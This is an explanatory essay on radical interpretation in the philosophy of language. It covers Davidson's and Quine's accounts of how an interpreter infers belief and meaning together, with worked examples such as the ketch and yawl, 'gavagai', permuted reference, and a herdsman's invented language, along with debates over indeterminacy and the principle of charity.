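# Radical interpretation: working out what speakers believe and what their words mean at the same time

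## Why can belief and meaning not be inferred separately?

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, starting with no knowledge of either. The American philosopher Donald Davidson introduced the term in a 1973 paper of that title. He adapted the idea from his former teacher W. V. O. Quine, whose book *Word and Object* (1960) describes radical translation, in which a linguist arrives among speakers of an unknown language and builds a translation manual from their behaviour alone. Davidson read the manuscript while Quine was a visiting fellow at Stanford in 1958–59. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, quote his later remark that its central idea "changed my life". They also point out that Davidson wanted a theory that states what a language's sentences mean, whereas a translation manual pairs them with sentences of another language.

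The unknown language is a convenient example, but Davidson thought the problem was just as real between speakers of the same language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* quotes him as saying that interpretation is "domestic as well as foreign". People just have more and better information about the neighbours they talk to every day.

If nothing about speakers and their surroundings determines which combination of beliefs and meanings is correct, words may have no definite meanings. A listener who cannot tell whether a speaker has a false belief or is using words in an unfamiliar way also cannot safely learn what is true from what people say.

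### One observation, two unknowns

Davidson's interpreter starts from the attitude he called holding true, which is accepting a sentence as true. An interpreter can detect this attitude before knowing what the sentence means. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines a subject, Karl, whose language might turn out to be Pig Latin. An interpreter can discover that Karl accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay", but can't infer from this that he believes snow is white without knowing what the sentence means.

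Holding a sentence true is also different from uttering it, since people lie, joke and recite. Sorting sincere utterances from the rest already takes some guesswork about what the speaker wants. Davidson assumed that an interpreter could do this from behaviour. That is a substantial assumption, but even if it is true, the interpreter still cannot infer belief and meaning separately.

The reason is that acceptance has two sources. A speaker accepts a sentence because of what the speaker takes it to mean and because of what the speaker believes to be so. In the simplest form:

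*A speaker holds sentence s true at time t if s means that p, and the speaker believes at t that p.*

The interpreter observes the acceptance and has to fill in *p* twice, once as the sentence's meaning and once as the speaker's belief. Knowing either one would be enough to work out the other, but the radical interpreter knows neither. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, calls holding true "the vector of two forces". The interpreter is in much the same position as a physicist who measures only the combined force on an object, which can be split into two component forces in endlessly many ways.

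If there are no limits on what a speaker might believe, any assignment of meanings to the speaker's sentences can fit every possible observation of which sentences the speaker holds true. The interpreter only has to credit the speaker with believing, on each occasion, whatever the accepted sentences mean under that assignment, and with not believing whatever the others mean. For example, if a man accepts "That is a yawl" as a boat goes by, an interpreter who takes "yawl" to mean *teapot* can say the man believes that a teapot is going by. Anyone would reject this interpretation because of a view about what people are likely to believe, but the interpreter did not get that view from the man's acceptance of sentences.

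More data of the same kind would not help, because an interpreter can always invent more beliefs for the speaker to fit the data. Davidson therefore held that an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts "cannot take even a first step" without knowing or assuming a great deal about the speaker's beliefs. He proposed assuming the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should find speakers mostly right and mostly coherent by the interpreter's own standards.

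### The ketch and the yawl

In Davidson's example, two English speakers are watching boats. A ketch sails by and one of them says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, with the smaller one, the jigger, towards the stern. The jigger is ahead of the rudder post on a ketch and behind it on a yawl.

Perhaps the friend has mistaken a ketch for a yawl and now has a false belief. Or perhaps he saw the boat clearly but uses "yawl" slightly differently from his companion. Davidson gives only these two explanations. The table specifies what the different use might be and adds a less obvious kind of mistake. Each row pairs a meaning with a belief, and the last three columns show which word the friend would use for a boat if that pair were correct.

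| What "yawl" means to the friend | What he believes about the passing boat | The ketch, far off | The same ketch, alongside | A real yawl, alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yawl, as in the dictionary | It is a yawl, because he has misseen the jigger | "yawl" | not "yawl" | "yawl" |
| A ketch | It is a ketch | "yawl" | "yawl" | not "yawl" |
| A ketch or a yawl | It is one or the other | "yawl" | "yawl" | "yawl" |
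| A yawl, as in the dictionary | It is a yawl, because he thinks rudder posts stand further forward than they do | "yawl" | "yawl" | "yawl" |

If the friend used "yawl" in the dictionary sense and believed the boat was a ketch, he would not have called it a yawl, barring a slip of the tongue. The original remark therefore rules out that combination of meaning and belief, but it does not determine which of the remaining combinations is correct.

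Hearing the friend repeat himself, insist, or call a hundred more ketches "yawls" from the same distance would not help, because all four rows would still be possible. Bringing the ketch alongside in good light would help more, since he would take his words back if he had only seen the jigger wrongly. Davidson reasons similarly that if the friend has good eyesight and a favourable line of sight, it is more plausible that he uses the word differently and has made no mistake about the boat. Bringing a real yawl alongside would then show whether he applies the word only to ketches or to both kinds of boat.

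Both tests rely on the assumption that a person with good eyes who stands next to a boat has a true belief about where its jigger is. This assumption is very reasonable, and it is also a small application of the principle of charity. Without it, we couldn't use the close-up view to distinguish a false belief about the boat from a different meaning of the speaker's words.

Even then, two explanations remain. A friend who uses "yawl" for both kinds of boat behaves exactly like a friend who gives the word its dictionary meaning but is mistaken about where rudder posts are. The interpreter could ask him to point to the rudder post. Suppose he points to a spot a metre too far forward. Either he is wrong about rudder posts or he uses "rudder post" for some other fitting, so the interpreter faces the same choice about a new word.

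In real life the companion can settle this quickly, because they understand nearly everything else the friend says and can keep asking questions. Davidson says that in such cases people interpret an odd detail against a background of shared beliefs and a working method of translation. A radical interpreter has no such background, so even "Point to the rudder post" is another sentence to interpret.

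The boat is also an easy case because it is in plain view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an interpreter has more freedom in choosing an interpretation when the sentences a speaker accepts are less closely tied to the speaker's situation. One of Davidson's sample sentences, "Perseverance keeps honor bright", is not about anything an interpreter can see.

### Could one of the two come first?

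Davidson argued that an interpreter cannot first work out a speaker's beliefs by watching what he does and then turn to his words, because actions other than speech don't distinguish beliefs finely enough. A man who runs down to the pier may show that he thinks a boat is coming in. It is much harder to see what he could do, short of talking, to show he believes that perseverance keeps honor bright. To make fine distinctions among his beliefs, the interpreter must already understand his speech, but understanding his speech requires knowing many of his beliefs. Davidson concluded that the interpreter must work out both together, in a single theory, from evidence that assumes neither. His paper *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) develops this demand using analogies from decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty.

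Speakers who share a vocabulary may still mean different things by it, so an interpreter cannot take the meanings for granted and infer beliefs from them. Davidson imagines himself as a Minister of Scientific Language who wants people to talk about states of the body instead of emotions and thoughts. Even if everyone adopts the new phrases, the minister cannot tell whether they have given up the old ideas, because they may be using the physiological words to mean what they used to mean by the mental ones.

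The same doubt arises in the history of science. The philosophers of science Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn argued that words such as "mass" and "element" change their meaning when one major theory replaces another, so the old and new theories can't be translated into each other. But one could instead say that scientists kept the meanings and changed their beliefs. Davidson argued that when people think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in their beliefs or their concepts. He used this against Kuhn and Feyerabend, arguing that if nothing separates the two kinds of difference, talk of radically different conceptual schemes has no clear sense. One could also take it as a reason to question the distinction between differences of belief and differences of concept.

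Lewis disagreed about the order of work. His general problem was to start from all the physical facts about Karl and "solve for the rest", meaning Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. He was asking how the physical facts fix the facts about mind and language, and he imagined an all-knowing investigator only to dramatise this question. On this view, Davidson's problem is part of a larger one. Davidson takes as given which of Karl's sentences he believes, and asks what the content of those beliefs is and what the sentences mean.

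Lewis suspected that this part, taken alone, might be "severely indeterminate" even if the whole problem has a fairly definite solution. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and all the evidence he has met with in his life, and then work out what his words mean. In the first stage, speech would count only as bodily movement. So Lewis agreed that knowing which sentences Karl accepts leaves both belief and meaning unknown, but he rejected the restriction to that evidence. It is unclear whether his wider evidence can identify beliefs as specific as the one about perseverance. Lewis only hoped that the two stages could be taken separately. If they couldn't, the investigator would try out complete solutions, each covering beliefs, desires and meanings together.

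### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

An interpreter might fail to find the one right answer in two quite different ways, and much of the later dispute depends on distinguishing them.

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits more than one hypothesis, though one of them may still be correct. For example, suppose nobody measured the temperature of a room at noon yesterday, and the only trace is a dish of softened butter. The butter is consistent with both 20 and 23 degrees Celsius, but the room still had some temperature, which a thermometer would have shown.

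Suppose somebody asks whether the room was really at 20, on the Celsius scale, or really at 68, on the Fahrenheit scale. No thermometer could help, because no fact about the room makes one answer right and the other wrong. This is an example of indeterminacy, where no fact of any kind settles which hypothesis is correct.

If the friend sails away before anyone can question him, the evidence underdetermines whether he misjudged the boat or uses "yawl" in his own way. Most people would say that one of these is true nevertheless. The indeterminacy claim is that in some cases, two interpretations that assign different meanings would both fit everything the speaker did and would have done, along with every other physical fact, and no further fact would make one of them correct.

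The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1968 that Quine had shown only that translation goes beyond its evidence, as every scientific theory does. Nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees, he argued, so there is no reason to treat translation differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because even after scientists settle on one complete theory of nature, rival translations remain compatible with it. Quine also held that there are facts about a subject only if the physical facts fix them, and he concluded that nothing makes one of the rival translations correct.

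The argument depends heavily on that second premise. A reader who thinks that physical facts don't fix all facts about meaning can accept everything above about ketches and yawls and conclude only that the evidence underdetermines meaning. So can a reader who thinks Quine counted too few physical facts, since for translation he admitted only speakers' dispositions to verbal behaviour.

Davidson accepted indeterminacy and was not troubled by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his position by comparing interpretations to temperature scales. The comparison suggests he was untroubled because rival interpretations that do equally well all describe the same underlying pattern, and meaning is whatever they have in common. If Quine is right, the comparison somewhat understates the problem. He argued that the same sentence could be true on one translation and false on another equally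 good one, whereas a Celsius reading never contradicts its Fahrenheit equivalent.

Lewis accepted that the requirements might leave some things undetermined. There might be more than one way to divide a sentence into meaningful parts, for instance, or different possible compromises when no interpretation satisfies every requirement. But he did not accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the requirements perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, what he wants or when his sentences are true. If someone proved that the known requirements allowed this, he wrote, that would show that we had not yet found all the requirements.

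## What did Quine's imagined linguist show?

Quine's linguist in *Word and Object* has no interpreter, no dictionary and no related language to help her.

### From a rabbit to a dictionary

A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess at what it means. She wouldn't get far by waiting for more remarks like this, because the speaker offers only one at a time. Suppose three of the language's sentences mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". When he volunteers the one that means "Rabbit", she can't tell that he would also have agreed to the one that means "Animal". She has to put sentences to him herself and see whether he agrees.

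For this, the linguist needs to recognise a yes and a no. Gestures are unreliable, since some peoples use nearly the reverse of ours. Suppose the speaker answers her questions with "Evet" or "Yok". She can repeat his remarks back to him and see which word he answers with, since a person usually agrees with what he has just said. She can also reply to his remarks with each word and see which one he takes more calmly. If her later work goes badly, she can guess again. Quine (1970), in *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, conceded that even this step involves a small hypothesis of the kind that causes trouble later.

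She can now test when the speaker accepts a sentence. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for one speaker at one time, as a pair of classes:

*stimulus meaning of S = ⟨stimulations that would prompt assent to S, stimulations that would prompt dissent from S⟩*

A visual stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eye over a short period. It prompts assent only if the speaker could have answered no beforehand and would switch to yes after receiving it. This condition rules out stimulations that only happen to come before a yes. For example, a speaker who believes that his neighbour is away tracking a giraffe will say so all day, whatever he sees. Quine spoke of stimulations rather than rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same yes as a real one.

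The linguist translates "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" if roughly the same stimulations would prompt a speaker to accept "Gavagai" and her to accept "Rabbit". The match is never exact. Quine imagines a local fly that hovers around rabbits. Speakers who know about the fly will accept "Gavagai" when they see a blurred shape in the grass with the fly above it, but the linguist would not accept "Rabbit". The speakers may have an extra belief about the fly, or the fly may have become part of what "Gavagai" means. Quine thought no experiment could distinguish these possibilities when the whole community shares the belief, so the difficulty about the yawl arises even for the first sentence the linguist translates.

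Speakers agree almost perfectly about when to accept "Red" and slightly less well about "Rabbit". They agree very little about "Bachelor", because the sight of a man's face prompts a yes only from people who know he is unmarried. Quine called a sentence an observation sentence to the degree that its stimulus meaning is the same for all speakers, and the linguist can translate these sentences first. To translate "Bachelor", she would have to learn the language as a child does.

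### Logic and charity

The linguist can also find the words for "not", "and" and "or" by asking yes-or-no questions. An expression means "not" if adding it to any short sentence turns the speaker's yes into a no and his no into a yes. A construction means "and" if he accepts the compound exactly when he accepts each part. It means "or" if he rejects the compound exactly when he rejects each part. Quine required short sentences because people get confused by long ones.

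These tests make it very hard to report that a distant people accept plain contradictions. To accept "p and not p", a speaker would have to accept *p* and also accept "not p", which by the test for "not" means rejecting *p*. If speakers accept a sentence that the manual translates as "p and not p", then the translation of some word in it has failed its test, and the linguist should correct the manual. We do the same with speakers of our own language. When somebody answers "Yes and no", we assume he took the question in two senses.

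Quine borrowed the phrase "principle of charity" from the philosopher Neil Wilson, who had proposed taking a name to refer to whatever makes the most statements true. In Quine's own version, when a translation makes someone seem silly beyond a certain point, a bad translation is more likely than a silly speaker. He would still let a linguist conclude that a people believed all rabbits are reincarnated men, if avoiding this made the rest of the translation manual much more complicated.

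Plain contradictions are different, because the tests rule them out by definition. The linguist would not have translated a word as "and" if the speakers had used it differently, so she has not discovered that they follow familiar logic.

The tests do not extend to "all" and "some". Whether "All rabbits are timid" is true depends on which objects the word "rabbit" applies to, and stimulus meaning does not determine that.

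### The argument from below

To go further, the linguist has to divide sentences into words and guess an English equivalent for each. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. They have to fit the observation sentences and logical words she has already translated, but this leaves her a lot of freedom. The word "gavagai" might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to rabbit stages, which are brief slices of a rabbit's life. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part and a stage, so all three readings fit the same stimulations. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

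Quine thought that asking speakers couldn't settle whether "gavagai" applies to rabbits or to rabbit parts. The linguist could point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes seems to rule out parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But her question uses a phrase that she has translated as "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same rabbit as", someone talking about rabbit parts would also say yes. He thought a translator could always compensate in this way by changing other translations in the manual.

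Quine admitted that he couldn't produce two complete manuals that differ in this way, since each would take the work of an entire translation, but he thought there could be "no doubt" that they exist. Dolan (1967) argued that the indeterminacy doctrine does not follow from the analysis Quine gave to support it.

We can prove that a stranger kind of rival interpretation exists. Suppose a world contains only a rabbit, an owl and a stone, named "Flo", "Ott" and "Peb". Let *f* be a function that takes the rabbit to the owl, the owl to the stone and the stone to the rabbit. Quine called functions like this proxy functions. We can then reinterpret the language using two rules. If a name referred to *x*, it now refers to *f(x)*. If a predicate applied to *x*, it now applies to *f(x)*, and likewise for pairs of objects.

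| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Flo" | the rabbit | the owl |
| "Ott" | the owl | the stone |
| "Peb" | the stone | the rabbit |
| "is furry" | the rabbit | the owl |
| "is alive" | the rabbit and the owl | the owl and the stone |
| "watches" | the owl, of the rabbit | the stone, of the owl |

"Flo is furry" was true because "Flo" referred to the rabbit and "is furry" applied to it. It is still true, because "Flo" now refers to the owl and "is furry" now applies to the owl. "Peb is alive" was false and is still false, because "Peb" now refers to the rabbit and "is alive" applies only to the owl and the stone. "Ott watches Flo" stays true. In general, for any object *x* and predicate *F*:

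*F applied to x under the old interpretation if and only if F applies to f(x) under the new one.*

So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth values depend only on those of their parts. Sentences with "some", "all" and "is identical to" also keep theirs, because *f* maps exactly one object to each object. For example, "Something is alive and not furry" was true because of the owl and is now true because of the stone. Three objects can be permuted in six ways, one of which changes nothing, so this language has five alternatives to its ordinary interpretation.

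The permutation also works if the facts change. The new "is furry" applies to the owl if and only if the rabbit has fur, so "Flo is furry" is true in the same circumstances as before and has the same probability. The linguist therefore can't tell the interpretations apart from a speaker's yes or no in different circumstances. Hilary Putnam later used permutations to question whether words have definite referents at all.

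A natural objection to the claim that "Flo" refers to an owl is that the speaker's use of "Flo" is causally connected with the rabbit and not with the owl. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, points out that this objection is much weaker against Quine's original example, because whatever is causally connected with a rabbit is usually also connected with its parts and stages. But Williams does not think anyone can give a formal proof, like the one for permutations, for the readings that use parts or stages, so those readings may still be wrong for some sentences.

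### Evans's white rabbit

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that they do. If "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts, it is hard to say what "white" applies to, as Williams explains. If "white" applies to white things, a brown rabbit's white foot counts as a "white rabbit", because it is both white and a rabbit part. If it applies to parts of white rabbits, "white rabbit" works but "white house" does not. If it applies to parts of anything white, the brown rabbit's foot counts again, because it is part of a white thing, namely itself.

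Jerry Fodor added a similar case. An undetached rabbit ear is part of a rabbit and part of an ear, so on this reading the sentence "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" is true. Speakers would reject that sentence, and Quine counted that sort of behaviour as evidence.

A defender of Quine could translate "white" differently depending on the noun beside it, as "part of a white rabbit" or "part of a white house". Quine explicitly allowed translations to vary with context. Evans conceded he had not shown that every such scheme must fail, and Williams later wrote detailed rules for all three readings, covering a fragment of English that includes tense and possibility.

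Evans's more basic complaint was that Quine ignored simplicity. If speakers seem to use "white" in the same way everywhere, we have some reason to prefer a theory that gives it one rule. Quine thought preferences like this help linguists choose a translation manual but are not evidence of what speakers mean. This is a difficult position for him, because he treated simplicity as a guide to truth in physics. He needed an independent reason to think there is no truth about translation for simplicity to guide us to.

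### The argument from above

By 1970 Quine thought readers had paid too much attention to "gavagai". He wrote that the example showed at most that the reference of words is open. The whole sentence "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning on every reading, so the example gives no sentence that is true on one translation and false on another.

Quine mentioned an example from Gilbert Harman in which the truth of a sentence depends on how numbers are defined. Mathematicians can define numbers as sets in several ways. On John von Neumann's definition, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. On Ernst Zermelo's, the only member of 5 is 4, so 3 is not. But Quine acknowledged that "3 is a member of 5" makes no sense to people who have not already identified numbers with sets.

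Quine's main argument starts from physics. Suppose we knew the truth about every observable event, including the ones nobody saw. Quine expected wide agreement that two physical theories, A and B, could both fit all these truths and still contradict each other. For example, both could be Newton's physics, with A adding that the centre of mass of the universe is at absolute rest and B adding that it drifts in some direction at one metre per second. No observation could decide between them, because we can only measure how things move relative to other things.

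Suppose a translator who accepts A meets a foreign physicist. She can match his observation sentences with her own. For his theoretical sentences she has only analytical hypotheses, and her evidence for these is that they translate his observation sentences correctly. Since A and B agree about all possible observations, she can accept A herself and translate him as believing either one. In the Newtonian case, she would translate him as believing B by adding the same metre per second to every absolute velocity he mentions.

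Showing the foreigner new data would not help the linguist find out which theory he believed, because both theories fit all the data. Questioning him would not help either, because she could translate his answers to fit either theory. Quine denied that the answer was hidden in the foreigner's brain, since a distinction we can express in mental vocabulary need not correspond to a physical difference. He doubted that it even made sense to ask which theory the foreigner really believed.

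In my Newtonian example, simplicity favours A, because the extra metre per second makes the other translation more cumbersome for no benefit. Quine needed a case in which both translations are about equally simple, and he said only that we can imagine one. He also said that readers need accept only as much indeterminacy in translation as they accept underdetermination in physics. He himself accepted both for ordinary talk about ordinary objects. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later almost gave up the claim that the rival theories could contradict each other. If he was right, this argument no longer shows that equally good translations can give a speaker contradictory beliefs.

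The example of A and B also illustrates Quine's reply to Chomsky that translation stays open even after we settle on a theory of nature. Once the translator adopts A, she has taken a view about all the physical facts, including whether the universe is drifting. She still has to choose between two translations of what the foreigner says, and she can't work out from A which one is correct.

This reply works only if A leaves the choice open. Robert Kirk raised a dilemma about this in 1986. If correct translation requires only matching observation sentences, the indeterminacy follows immediately, without the argument about physics. If it requires more, Quine hasn't shown that the other facts leave the choice open. I think this is a serious problem for the argument. Two people who behave identically might still differ in how their brains store and combine information. Quine excluded such differences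 because he thought meaning included nothing beyond what people could learn from observable behaviour.

If Quine was right about that, the indeterminacy applies to our own words too. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock objected that people know what they themselves mean, and in a different way from a translator. Quine could reply that we ordinarily take our own words at face value, but on his view this is a practical choice of translation manual, and no fact makes it the correct one.

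## How does Davidson's interpreter get from assent to meaning?

Davidson's interpreter has to connect a speaker's sentences with the world, which even a perfect translation manual would not do. A reader who knew neither German nor French could learn from one that "Schnee ist weiss" means the same as "La neige est blanche" without knowing that either sentence is about snow. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson described how the interpreter could make this connection, using a format for theories of meaning that he had proposed some years earlier.

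### Truth in place of meaning

In *Truth and Meaning* (1967), Davidson started from the view, already accepted by most philosophers of language, that a theory of meaning must show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. People learn a limited number of words but understand sentences they have never met before, so a limited set of rules must cover every sentence.

The obvious form for these results is "*s* means that *p*". But Davidson wanted to explain what "means that" comes to, so he could not take it for granted. He borrowed a different form from the logician Alfred Tarski:

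*Sentence s is true in the speaker's language if and only if p.*

A T-sentence has the form "*s* is true if and only if *p*", where *s* names a sentence. Tarski wanted to define truth for formal languages, and he counted a definition as adequate only if it yielded a T-sentence for every sentence of the language, with *p* translating the sentence named by *s*. He could use translation to define truth because he could assume that he knew the correct translations. A radical interpreter can't assume this, and Davidson hoped to use truth to explain meaning. He therefore dropped the requirement that *p* be a translation and asked only that every T-sentence be true.

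The truth of most everyday sentences also depends on who speaks and when, so Davidson's T-sentences mention both. For instance, "Es regnet" is true when a German speaker says it at a given time if and only if it is raining near that speaker at that time. Someone who knew such a condition for every German sentence, and knew how it depended on the sentence's words, would know much of what she needs to understand German.

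### Five sentences and a boulder

Suppose an interpreter meets a herdsman and has heard only six words of his language. She can already tell when he holds a sentence true. She waits until he points at something, says four sentences to him, and writes down which ones he accepts.

| What he is pointing at | "Dor mip" | "Dor sul" | "Na dor mip" | "Dor ond" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A black goat, close by | yes | yes | no | yes |
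| A white goat, close by | yes | no | no | yes |
| A black dog, close by | no | yes | yes | no |
| A spring of water, close by | no | no | yes | yes |
| A black boulder, far off at dusk | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The same boulder, from beside it | no | yes | yes | no |

He also accepts a fifth sentence, "Ru mip ond", whatever he is pointing at.

Davidson's interpreter looks for logical structure first. Quine's linguist tested for "not", "and" and "or" separately, but Davidson wanted to fit all of elementary logic onto the language at once, including "all", "some" and "is identical to". The evidence is which sentences nearly everyone always accepts or always rejects, and which sentences people accept once they have accepted others. Here, adding "na" to a sentence switches the answer between yes and no. The herdsman also accepts "Dor ond" every time he accepts "Dor mip", as he should if "Ru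 mip ond" means that every mip is ond. The interpreter guesses that "dor" picks out the thing he is pointing at and that "mip", "sul" and "ond" describe it.

She then turns to the sentences he accepts on some occasions and rejects on others. The things he saw from close by support a generalisation:

*The herdsman holds "Dor mip" true at time t if and only if he is pointing at a goat at t.*

From this she moves to a T-sentence:

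*"Dor mip" is true when the herdsman says it at t if and only if he is pointing at a goat at t.*

The T-sentence looks like the generalisation, but it is about when "Dor mip" is true, not when the speaker accepts it. To get from the generalisation to the T-sentence, the interpreter has to assume that what he accepts about things in plain view is mostly true. This assumption, an application of the principle of charity, lets her hold his beliefs steady, as far as possible, while she solves for the meanings of his words.

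She can work out in the same way that "sul" means "is black". Davidson left sentences for last if speakers disagree about them or if their acceptance does not follow visible changes. "Ru mip ond" is one of these, and "ond" is difficult because goats and a spring share no obvious visible feature that dogs and boulders lack. Perhaps it means "sacred" or "belonging to the village". She would need many more of his sentences to decide, but she can translate it as "sacred" for now. Charity does not require her to agree with him that goats are sacred.

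She now has a small theory of his language:

| Expression | Rule |
|---|---|
| "dor" | refers to the thing the speaker is pointing at |
| "mip" | applies to a thing if and only if it is a goat |
| "sul" | applies to a thing if and only if it is black |
| "ond" | applies to a thing if and only if it is sacred |
| "dor" + a describing word | is true if and only if the word applies to what "dor" refers to |
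| "na" + a sentence | is true if and only if the sentence is not true |
| "ru" + two describing words | is true if and only if the second word applies to everything the first applies to |

The rule for "na" makes "Na dor mip" true if and only if "Dor mip" is not true. "Dor mip" is true if and only if "mip" applies to what "dor" refers to, which means that the thing the speaker is pointing at is a goat. So "Na dor mip" is true if and only if he is pointing at something that is not a goat. The interpreter can use the same rules to work out when "Na dor ond" and "Ru sul mip" are true, though she has never heard either sentence. She can do the same for endlessly many others, because "na" can go in front of any sentence, including one that already begins with "na".

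Her theory fits everything in the first table except three answers about the boulder at dusk. The speaker accepted "Dor mip" and "Dor ond" and rejected "Na dor mip", and he was wrong each time. She could make all twenty-four answers correct by changing the rules for "mip" and "ond" so that both words also apply to any boulder the speaker sees from far off at dusk.

Davidson wanted speakers to come out right only where that is plausible, so the interpreter doesn't have to accept this change, as she would if charity meant making as many of a speaker's sentences true as possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interpreter attributes a false belief when what she knows about the speaker makes it more reasonable to do so than not. People often misjudge shapes in bad light, and a single false belief, that the boulder is a goat, explains all three wrong answers. The other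 theory needs the same strange addition to two words, and she would have to add to it again whenever he made another mistake.

The interpreter therefore judges the theory as a whole and may revise any part of it. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, say she builds a Tarski-style theory and then tests it against the speaker's behaviour. If the herdsman later calls sheep "mip" in broad daylight, she should change the rule for "mip" rather than conclude that he can't recognise sheep.

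### True T-sentences that give the wrong meaning

Davidson's weaker requirement on T-sentences creates a problem. Consider this one:

*"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.*

The German sentence is true because snow is white, and the English sentence after "if and only if" is true because grass is green. The whole T-sentence is therefore true, but nobody would learn from it what the German sentence means.

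Davidson replied that an interpreter never tests a T-sentence on its own. To derive "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green", she would need rules for the words, such as a rule that "Schnee" refers to grass and "weiss" applies to green things. She would then expect Germans to say "Das ist Schnee" while pointing at a lawn, but they say it while pointing at snow.

He also required T-sentences to be laws, which hold in circumstances that have not come up as well as in those that have. Suppose every goat in the herdsman's village wears a bell and nothing else does. The interpreter could then read "mip" as "wearing a bell", and her T-sentences would be true on every occasion so far. But if she took the bell off a goat and the herdsman still accepted "Dor mip", she could reject this reading.

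These replies deal with rules that happen to fit the facts, but not with rules that would fit whatever the facts were. Suppose the interpreter decides that "mip" applies to a thing if and only if it is a goat and seven is a prime number. Seven is prime in all circumstances, so this rule gives the right result for every goat, dog and boulder, with or without a bell. She could drop the part about seven because it complicates the rule for no benefit, but Quine denied that simplicity is evidence of what speakers mean. Davidson did not claim that a T-sentence states what a sentence means. He thought an interpreter must also know how the T-sentence follows from a theory of the whole language, and what evidence supports that theory. But he still needs a reason to prefer the shorter rule, since the longer one also belongs to a theory of the whole language and fits the same behaviour.

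### From Caesar to the whole language

The principle of charity began as a way of finding out who a name refers to. In Neil Wilson's 1959 example, a man called Charles makes exactly five statements using the name "Caesar". He says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was assassinated on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and was married to Boadicea.

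If "Caesar" refers to Julius Caesar, the first four statements are true and the last is false. If it refers to Boadicea's husband Prasutagus, a king in Britain about a century later, only the statement about the marriage is true. According to Wilson's rule, which Jackman quotes, we should choose the individual who makes "the largest possible number" of the speaker's statements true. So Charles is talking about Julius Caesar and has one false belief, about whom Caesar married.

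Wilson could count true statements because he already understood all the other words Charles used. Quine applied charity mainly to logic, where a translator should avoid translations in which speakers contradict themselves. Davidson's interpreter has to apply it to every kind of sentence and start before she understands any of the words.

Davidson later divided charity into two principles. According to the principle of coherence, an interpreter should find a speaker's beliefs largely consistent and his reasoning largely sound. According to the principle of correspondence, she should assume that he responds to the same features of his surroundings as she would in his place, and that he is mostly right about them. Coherence let the interpreter read "ru" as "every", because the herdsman drew the conclusions that someone who believed "every mip is ond" should draw. Correspondence let her read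 "mip" as "goat". She needed both principles because she could not distinguish goats from dogs by logic alone, or work out what "ru" does from a list of things he pointed at.

It is hard to say what being "mostly right" means, because there is no clear way to count beliefs. Suppose the herdsman thinks he has twelve goats but has eleven. He also has endlessly many true beliefs, such as that he has fewer than thirteen goats, fewer than fourteen, and so on. But he has endlessly many false ones too, such as that he has twelve goats and fewer than thirteen dogs, or twelve goats and fewer than fourteen dogs, so neither kind is in the majority.

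One could count sentences instead. In *Charity and Error-Theoretic Nominalism*, Båve considers a principle on which an acceptable interpretation must make true a high enough ratio of the accepted sentences containing each expression. This is more exact but much more demanding. Some philosophers think numbers do not exist and that ordinary statements about them are therefore false. If the principle were correct, these philosophers would be wrong just because people accept so many sentences about numbers. It would be surprising if a rule for interpreting speakers could refute them.

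Davidson did not give a ratio. He later preferred to speak of optimising agreement, with some errors counting for more than others. A mistake about a goat at arm's length makes a speaker much harder to understand than a mistake about why goats fall ill. This fits how people judge one another, but it makes the principle of charity less precise. To apply the principle, an interpreter must already have a view about which mistakes people are likely to make.

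### Does an interpreter have any choice?

Davidson came to think the word "charity" was misleading because it suggests generosity. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* he wrote that charity is "not an option, but a condition of having a workable theory". An interpreter who assumed nothing about the herdsman's beliefs would have no more reason to translate "Dor mip" as "That is a goat" than as "That is a teapot".

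Davidson added that even mistakes require a background of true belief. To mistake a boulder for a goat, the herdsman must have some idea of what a goat is. If he thought that goats were made of stone, never moved and lay on hillsides, he would probably not be mistaken about the boulder, because it would make more sense to say that he was thinking of boulders all along.

The argument shows that an interpreter needs some assumption about belief, but showing that she needs this one takes more work. Suppose she assumed instead that the herdsman was always wrong. She could then take each of his sentences to mean the opposite of what it means on her present theory, so "Dor mip" would mean "That is not a goat". This theory is definite and fits his answers equally well. But if his language has a word for "or", she would have to translate it as "and". When he accepted the sentence that means "Either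 that is a goat or it is not" on her present theory, she would have to report that he believed the thing both was and was not a goat. The principle of coherence rules this out, so the two halves of charity support each other. He would also keep trying to milk animals he believed were not goats, although this evidence comes from his actions, not from the sentences he accepts.

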